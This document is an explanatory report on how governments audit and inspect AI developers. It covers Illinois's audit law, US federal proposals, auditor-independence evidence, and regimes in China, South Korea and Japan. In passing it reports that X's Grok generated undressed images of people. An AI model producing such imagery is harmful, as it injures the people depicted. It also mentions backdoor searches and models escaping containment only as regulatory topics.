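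President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to counter state AI laws. Davis Polk describes it as a set of directives, including potential lawsuits, aimed at "the most onerous and excessive" state laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to bring those lawsuits, and other agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with such laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) less accurately describes the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws, which a president cannot do because an order cannot cancel a state statute.

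Colorado's 2024 Act was an early target. The order criticised it by name, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging it. Colorado replaced the Act the next month, so the dispute did not settle how far federal courts will let states regulate AI. A challenge to the frontier laws would raise different questions, because those laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do and do not restrict which decisions a system may make.

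Congress could override state laws much more securely than the president can. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A newer proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws and authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. State lawmakers urged Congress to reject it in June 2026, and StateScoop still described it as a discussion draft in November.

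Both frontier laws let officials accept federal incident reports in place of state ones if the federal standard is at least as strict, but Davis Polk found that no such standard existed. If a federal law overrode the state laws without imposing its own reporting duty, it would end the only compulsory reports on unreleased models that American officials are due to receive.

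## What happens when the law makes companies hire their own auditors?

When a law makes companies hire auditors, the auditors often get generous access, but they answer only the questions the law sets, and the company chooses and pays them. Illinois will impose the first such duty on frontier AI developers in 2028. Some evidence of how these audits work in practice comes from New York City, which already requires them for some hiring software, and the EU, which requires them for the largest online platforms.

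An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan. If the plan requires a hacking test before every release, the auditor looks for the dated results. A company with a vague plan can easily pass this kind of compliance audit. Judging whether the plan is adequate is harder, because someone has to decide whether the hacking test would catch a dangerous model.

### What the Illinois auditor can see

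Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and DLA Piper (2026) finds the three very similar except for the audits. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

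The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one of its sections. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents are in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it doesn't need a licence. It can keep the same client indefinitely. It may also be able to sell that client consulting services, since the Act does not define "financial interest".

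The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This improves on the California and New York laws, which give no outsider an express right to read redacted passages. However, the Act doesn't mention interviews with engineers or tests of the model, and the word "materials" does not clearly cover either.

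The Act also doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute over what is necessary. If a developer withheld a document, the auditor could decline to sign the report. The developer would then not have completed the required audit, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But an auditor that refused to sign would probably lose the client.

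For security, developers may restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or keep anything, and make it read documents on their premises. These limits are sensible for a file that explains how to disable a model's safeguards, but the Act doesn't require them to be proportionate. An auditor that leaves without notes will find it hard to show later what it saw.

The audit report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
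- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework
- the methods and the kind of information reviewed
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature

The assessment of internal controls comes closest to judging adequacy. An auditor could report that the safety chief has no power to delay a release, even if the framework never promised that power.

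### Can Illinois officials read the whole report?

The Act entitles officials only to a redacted version of the report, even if the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency asks for access. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both offices. The developer makes the redactions, on the same grounds as in California and New York.

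A later clause exempts "any unredacted version" in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, along with the auditor's notes and working papers. Legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain these documents somehow, but the clause does not give officials a right to receive them. The attorney general could try a subpoena under consumer protection law, since the Act leaves other legal powers intact. The report should still exist, because the developer must keep it for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

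In the invented case of the hidden hacking test, an Illinois auditor would have good reason to ask for the results of every test promised in the framework. But if the developer left the hacking test off its list, the auditor would need to search the test logs or question the engineers to find it, and the developer could argue that the Act entitles auditors only to materials. Even if the auditor found the test and reported a material deviation, the developer might redact the details as a cybersecurity risk.

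### The federal proposals

Three federal proposals would override the Illinois audit duty and replace it. One is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. Under the draft, the director of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would have to hire one. The verifiers would assess both compliance with the framework and whether the framework is adequate, and would report to CAISI, according to the lawmakers' summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

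The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned one part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The bill separates compliance from adequacy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, of any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million in the same period. The auditor would not need a licence, but the bill would expressly give it access to staff and systems.

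A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its plan is adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the answer. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A developer that refused the verifier access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

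Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $3 billion in benefits a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 200, the expected loss is $5 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the result would depend heavily on who makes the estimate.

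King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, similarly argues that verifiers should be allowed to compete and improve their methods, while the government revokes the licences of those whose work is inadequate.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would issue the licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that the bill creates this office in a single line among its definitions, although the Under Secretary must write most of the important rules. Those rules would include the limits on verifiers' conflicts of interest, so the bill's text alone does not show how independent verifiers would be.

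Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would regulate evaluators less strictly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would also have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. But he considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

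| Law or proposal | Who may examine the company | What they judge | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Any competent firm without a financial interest | Compliance | A redacted report |
| Great American AI Act draft | Verifiers licensed by CAISI | Compliance and adequacy | The verifiers' reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Any competent firm without a financial interest | Compliance | A redacted report, and probably an unredacted copy |
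| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Verifiers licensed by the Under Secretary | Adequacy | The full report and, on request, supporting material |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Models and practices, for catastrophic risk | Warnings of imminent risk, among other things |

The table uses the word "probably" because the FRONTIER Act is unclear. One clause gives the Under Secretary access only to the redacted compliance audit. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, and this requirement seems to cover the audit.

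None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in November. Anthropic said in October that it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws.

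The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterm elections and that her party should not wait until 2028. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed in January 2027, some very large developers might have no verifier until the middle of 2028. The bill allows 180 days to write the licensing rules and gives these developers a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

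### What happened in New York City

New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

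Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit.

The others didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover only tools that replace or largely determine a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so. If a recruiter reads the software's ranking but gives more weight to her own impression, the employer can conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, relying on an exemption or using no such software, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

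Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths rule's warning level. The tools may have been fair, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion may also explain the pattern, since an employer that got a bad result could stop using the tool or have its lawyers decide that the law never covered it. In the invented hiring case, the audit would have shown that women's selection rate was 0.75 times men's. The employer would have had to publish that figure but could have kept using the software, because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

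The city might have caught employers that wrongly exempted themselves, but it did little checking. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department.

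A system that waits for complaints was unlikely to find much, because many applicants wouldn't know that software had ranked them. The Comptroller's staff got a very different result by checking the same companies more carefully, which suggests that an audit law also needs officials who look for missing audits.

### What auditors of the largest platforms could see

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors better access. Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor all relevant data, let it into their premises and answer its questions. If they remove confidential passages from the public report, they must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, which Illinois does not require.

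The independence rules are also stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late November 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the work. EY audited Meta's and Google's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Auditors gave many services a negative conclusion on at least one duty. But some declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports lacked the conclusions readers most wanted.

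Article 37 auditors also have to judge whether a platform's measures are adequate, because the DSA requires platforms to reduce systemic risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Those terms are hard to measure. The EU's detailed audit rules require the platform to hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and auditors base their criteria partly on these. A platform that sets a low benchmark for "effective" therefore has an easier audit. Yearly audits also didn't prevent X from leaving Grok out of its risk reports.

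### Does a paying client get a lenient auditor?

An auditor who displeases a client may lose next year's contract, even if this year's fee is fixed and nobody mentions the risk. Competition can make this worse. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects unlicensed auditors to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Losing a client reduces an auditor's income immediately, whereas a missed fault may stay hidden for years before it damages the auditor's reputation or causes a scandal, which can destroy a firm.

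The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half chose and paid their auditors as usual. The auditors reported that 7% of this group exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements for the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

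For the other plants, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to recheck some of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution in response.

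Auditors in the same market reported much more honestly once their incentives changed, which shows that their leniency was a response to those incentives. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the auditors received all of them together.

### Which remedies have worked?

The Illinois act and the federal drafts all ban audit fees that depend on the result. This removes the crudest incentive for a favorable audit, but auditors can still be lenient in the hope of a renewed contract, so the ban would not have solved the problem in Gujarat. A central fund like the one in the experiment would go further. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of administering its act, and a legislature could use a similar levy to pay for the audits.

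Licensing alone has a poor record. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in a single year. Congress responded by restricting what auditors could sell to their clients and creating a public board to inspect audit firms.

Those inspections seem to help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the American board inspect them and some in countries that blocked it. Auditors who could be inspected reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. The two groups of countries differ in other ways too, but the result fits the one from Gujarat,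 where auditors also knew that somebody might check their work.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government check the work of licensed verifiers. Verifiers and developers would have to keep the material behind each report for five years, and the government could ask to see it or order a new assessment. An inspector in Illinois would have much less to check if the auditor was not allowed to take notes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. A cautious verifier would therefore put its doubts in writing. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main pressure on them to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence.

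The evidence on rotation, which forces a company to change auditors after some years, is mixed. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) studied Italy, which has long required rotation for listed companies. It found that new auditors spent more hours on the work and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in their first three years than later. In China, the individual partner in charge must rotate. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors there, by contrast, corrected more errors in a partner's last year before rotation and in the successor's first year, perhaps because both partners expected scrutiny.

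For AI developers, rotating the lead auditor seems more sensible than rotating the audit firm. Few organisations can examine a frontier model well, and some already have staff working inside developers under voluntary agreements. A strict rule on changing firms might force a developer to replace an auditor who understands its systems with one who needs a year to learn them.

When a regulator assigns the auditor, the company can no longer choose its own. Of these remedies, assignment has the strongest support from the Gujarat experiment, though only in combination with the others. Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act provides for assignment. Developers could reasonably object to an assigned auditor who also worked for a competitor or had weak security. A regulator could partly meet that objection by letting developers reject a nominee for stated reasons. Ofcom already has the power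 to choose the expert who examines an online service, at the service's expense.

Pollution is also much easier to recheck than AI safety. An engineer can return to a chimney, take a second reading and compare it with the legal limit. A second auditor could similarly confirm whether a developer ran the tests it promised, so the Gujarat remedies should work reasonably well for compliance audits. But if two verifiers disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200, the regulator may not be able to tell which was lenient.

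## How do China, South Korea and Japan inspect AI developers?

Chinese officials normally test public chatbots before launch. South Korea's science ministry investigates when it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. Japan's government asks companies questions, but they don't risk a fine if they don't answer.

China has no general AI law, though its planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). It relies instead on separate rules for different technologies, from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate people (解, 任 and 周, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026).

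### Who has to file in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, requires any service with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" to submit a filing. Rules translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) apply these terms to forums, chat rooms, short videos and anything else that lets the public express opinions or could incite people to act. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the filing requirement covers all typical chatbots and image generators.

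The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment before any generative AI service reached the public (Library of Congress, 2023), but the final text requires one only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt.

A provider may have to go through one or more of these procedures:

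- **Algorithm filing.** Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider submits details of its algorithm and a self-assessment report. If the papers are complete, officials must accept the filing within 30 working days, under the rules in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).
- **Generative AI filing.** The provider applies to the provincial internet office, which passes the application up to the national CAC, according to Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.
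- **Registration.** A company whose product calls a model that someone else has already filed needs only to register it with the local internet office.

According to ChinaTalk, algorithm filing in China is largely a formality, while generative AI filing involves several rounds in which officials test the model directly. Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI measures gives little indication of this difference, mentioning only a security assessment and algorithm filing.

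### What officials examine

The 2018 rules set out the basic security assessment. The provider carries it out or hires someone to do so, fixes any problems and submits a report before launch. Provincial or city internet offices and the police review the report on paper. They can ask for explanations, inspect the company on site or order the provider to repeat the assessment. If a service could seriously affect national security or public order, provincial or national officials must bring in experts.

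These rules date from before modern chatbots, and much of the report concerns how well a company can control its users. It must cover checks on users' real identities, logs of what they post and arrangements for helping the police. The questions more relevant to generative AI are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard, which states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation.

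The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The others include commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. It must also prepare 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and update all three sets monthly.

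| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
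| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A provider must also check each data source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The assessor reviews at least a tenth of the records of those checks. The assessor also reads contracts with data suppliers, checks for users' consent, and interviews the person responsible for intellectual property.

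These tests go further than questioning the public product in two ways. The assessor sees the training data, and the 90% pass mark applies to the model's unfiltered output, so a provider can't pass by adding a strict filter to a model that would otherwise fail. The assessment doesn't require the model's weights, but it includes records of the provider's own searches for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

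The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, along with topics such as gender and health. A chatbot that tried to pass by refusing to discuss any of these would fail.

However, the 90% pass mark applies to the overall score, and the standard sets no pass mark for individual risks. Suppose a provider's 2,000 questions include the minimum of 50 on sex discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it answered everything else acceptably.

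The provider also writes the question bank, so it knows the questions in advance. Officials who test the model themselves can use different questions, which is probably the main benefit of their direct testing. The organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, all of which have their own models to file. Their involvement helps explain why the tests are practical to run, and it may also have kept the pass marks achievable. In its introduction, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, such as those on personal data and copyright, when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

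### Is a filing number a licence?

A successful applicant gets a filing number, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes. A product must display the name of the model it uses and the model's filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

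The number of filings has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month. These figures cover only successful filings, so without a count of rejected or abandoned applications, outsiders cannot calculate how strict the system is.

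Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. According to ChinaTalk, Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many companies now merely register their security assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators began treating registration more like licensing. The text of the rules supports Zhang, because officials must accept a complete algorithm filing and the deadline falls after the service has started. But a company that must pass several rounds of official testing before it gets a number is in much the same position as one waiting for a licence. Sheehan's description therefore fits large public models better, while Zhang's fits the many smaller products that only call a model already on the list.

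In China, a developer must finish its model before officials will review it, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. In Beijing, the average filing time had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is a long time to hold back a finished model when competitors release new ones every few weeks, but it gives examiners far more time than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

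A filing number is less informative about the version people use a year later. The algorithm rules require providers to report changes to their filed information within ten working days, but the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists only one changed filing among more than 1,100 existing ones. Developers update models much more often than that, so most updates probably never reach the register. Under the national standard, the provider's own staff carry out the reassessment after an important update.

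### Inspections after launch

Chinese officials can inspect a generative AI service at any time. Article 19 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translated by AGORA) requires the provider to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and to give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance".

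Article 19 doesn't require officials to suspect a breach, or to try other means before demanding certain kinds of evidence. The EU sets such conditions for source code, whereas Chinese officials only have to consider the provider's help necessary. The article doesn't mention source code or model weights, but a provider would have little basis for arguing that "technical support" excludes them. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

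In China, at least seven kinds of authority share responsibility for inspecting AI developers, including the police and the authorities for industry, education and broadcasting. The police have their own inspection rules, the *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (DigiChina), which require officers to check, among other things, whether an internet company has helped the police with criminal and counter-terrorism investigations.

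The 2023 measures refer to other laws for penalties and set no fines of their own. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The algorithm rules add fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), including for serious cases in which a provider obtained its filing with false documents. The CAC can also cancel such a filing. Chinese authorities can block a foreign service in mainland China if it breaks the rules.

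The Cybersecurity Law carries heavier penalties. A network operator that obstructs a lawful inspection and refuses to stop can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Legislators amended the law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, and added a clause on AI safety and development, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) reports. The clause calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but gives inspectors no new power. The amendment's higher fines matter more to a chatbot company, which can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases of failing to stop prohibited content.

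Even that is small for a large developer, and losing the service or access to customers would usually hurt much more. Huawei, for example, now checks for a filing before accepting a generative AI product in its app store.

China's new rules on chatbots that imitate human personality or companionship took effect in July 2026. The rules, which the CAC and four other departments announced in April, require providers to manage security from deployment through upgrades to closure, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). One such chatbot was among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October.

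### The 2026 campaign

The CAC often enforces its rules through campaigns. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a four-month campaign announced on 30 April against AI disinformation, harm to children and low-grade content ("digital swill"). Officials would also check whether large models had registered and how providers reviewed safety.

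By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They had also removed over six million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets. Provincial offices chose their own methods. Beijing combined companies' self-checks with routine patrols and technical screening. Guangdong also sent officials to companies and summoned managers for warnings.

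The figure of 14,000 is more than six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October. This suggests that many products had skipped filing or registration, but the CAC didn't say how many lacked a filing and how many had broken other rules, such as the duty to label AI-generated images. It also didn't say what happened to each product, so some may have only been ordered to add a label. The campaign is better evidence that officials can search the market on a large scale than that they examine individual models closely.

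### South Korea: a complaint can open the door

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives inspection powers to the Minister of Science and ICT. Under Article 40, the minister can demand documents or send officials to investigate when the ministry discovers or suspects a breach of certain duties, or when someone reports one. These duties cover the labelling of AI-generated material, the safety of very large models and the handling of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and lending.

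South Korea's AI Basic Act lets officials enter a company's offices and other workplaces to examine its books, documents and other material. The country's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, unless a warning might lead the company to destroy evidence. The AI Basic Act doesn't mention testing a model, reading source code or obtaining weights. Officials might argue that "other material" covers them, but the Act has no detailed list of technical access powers like the European Commission's.

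Developers of the largest models must send the ministry some information even when they are not under investigation. Article 32 applies to systems that exceed a computing threshold, which the government has set at 10^26 operations, and meet further conditions on how advanced and risky they are. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. This resembles the reporting duties in California and New York, where the developer also writes the account that officials read.

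Foreign companies with no office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if they exceed certain revenue or user thresholds. The representative submits the safety results and serves as the ministry's contact, but the developer's engineers and test records may still be in California.

Developers do not need official approval before launching a model. The Act encourages providers of high-impact AI to get outside verification or certification before launch, and public bodies must give preference to products that have it. Verification is voluntary, and the preference does not affect companies that sell only to private customers.

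The penalties are low, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). The fine applies to a company that fails to tell users in advance that they are dealing with high-impact or generative AI, fails to appoint a required representative, or disobeys an order to stop or correct a breach.

Refusing to hand over documents or admit inspectors isn't on that list. The ministry could order the company to correct a breach and fine it for disobeying, but it must first establish that a breach took place, and the withheld documents may be the only proof. A company with something serious to hide could reasonably decide to refuse, although bad publicity and its wider dealings with the government would be reasons to cooperate.

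The ministry announced that it would not impose these fines for at least a year from January 2026, and would advise companies instead. It also said it would reserve investigations for exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The government wanted to give companies time to adapt, which is understandable for a new law with broad definitions. South Korea's inspection powers are therefore largely untested, and the first fines can't come before late January 2027.

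### Japan: questions and advice

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. Its closest equivalent to an inspection power is Article 16, which requires the government to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds.

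Article 7 of the Japanese Act requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures. The Act sets no penalty for refusing and gives officials no right to enter premises or order a test, so a company can answer their questions selectively or not at all. Officials can publicise what they learn, including that a company has been unhelpful. Businesses in Japan often follow government guidance that has no legal force, but an American developer with few staff in Tokyo may be less likely to do so.

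Japanese officials have already made requests of two AI developers. In October 2025, after people used OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to imitate Japanese anime characters, the government asked the company to avoid infringing copyright. In January 2026, Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, said the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve Grok because it was generating images of people undressed. She added that the government would consider legal measures if the problem continued.

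X tightened its restrictions on such images that month. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere were threatening fines at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the change how well Japan's approach works by itself.

Japanese officials have stronger powers under other laws. The Personal Information Protection Commission, for instance, can demand reports from companies that handle personal data and inspect their premises, and refusing is an offence. The commission warned OpenAI in June 2023 about collecting sensitive data for ChatGPT, more than a year before the AI Promotion Act reached Parliament.

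### Before launch or after?

| | When officials usually examine a product | What prompts them | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Before launch for public generative AI, with inspections afterwards | The launch itself, a campaign or a complaint | No filing number, a fine, or suspension of the service |
| South Korea | After launch, apart from reports on the largest models | A suspected breach, a report or a complaint | No specific fine for refusing, and up to 30 million won for disobeying a later order |
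| Japan | After a problem appears | Harm to people's rights, or public concern | Publicity, or action under another law |

An examination before launch can stop a faulty chatbot from reaching the public. China examines a much wider range of public chatbots this way than the EU does. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models need no approval, and most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. The drawback of examining chatbots before launch is that officials have to decide in advance which faults to look for. China's choices reflect its government's priorities, and its officials check for criticism of the state as well as sex discrimination.

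In the hypothetical hiring case, the Chinese procedure probably wouldn't reveal the fault. The vendor sells its ranking software to employers and doesn't offer it to the public, so the generative AI measures don't apply. The rejected applicant could still use China's data protection law, which lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them.

South Korea's Act would help her more, because it lists hiring as a high-impact use and her complaint would be enough to allow an investigation. The ministry could ask the vendor for its risk management plan and records of how it carried out the plan. It might have more trouble getting the shortlisting data, because an employer that only uses the software probably counts as a "user" under the Act, not an AI business. During the grace period, officials would also have to decide that a skewed shortlist was serious enough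 to investigate. In Japan, the government could study the case and advise the vendor, but she could not be sure that the vendor had changed anything.

The hidden hacking test reveals a different gap, which is that China's standard doesn't list the ability to break into computer networks among its 31 risks. An assessor might catch the model writing malicious code in reply to a question, which would count as prohibited content, but the tests grade single answers and wouldn't show what the model could do as an agent working for hours against a company's defences. A Chinese developer could therefore pass every test in the standard without disclosing the hacking result, though officials who heard about it later could demand the records under Article 19.

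South Korean officials could act on the former employee's report if the model exceeded the computing threshold, because leaving out the test might breach the duty to assess risks and submit the results. They could visit the developer's Seoul office, if it had one. In Japan, the Cabinet Office could ask the developer whether the test took place and would have to judge for itself whether to believe the answer.

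## How much access does an examiner need to find a fault?

The access an examiner needs depends on the fault. An examiner can detect a biased shortlist from the records of a few thousand applicants, without inspecting the software. Finding a rare failure from outside may take hundreds of thousands of queries, and a system's answers alone may never show that a company has tampered with its test results.

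### How many applicants, and how many queries?

Suppose hiring software shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women. The ratio is 0.8, exactly on the warning line of the four-fifths rule. An examiner wants a test that would detect a gap of this size four times in five (80% power) and would raise a false alarm only one time in twenty if there were no gap (the 5% level). A standard formula gives the number of applicants needed in each group:

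n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,450

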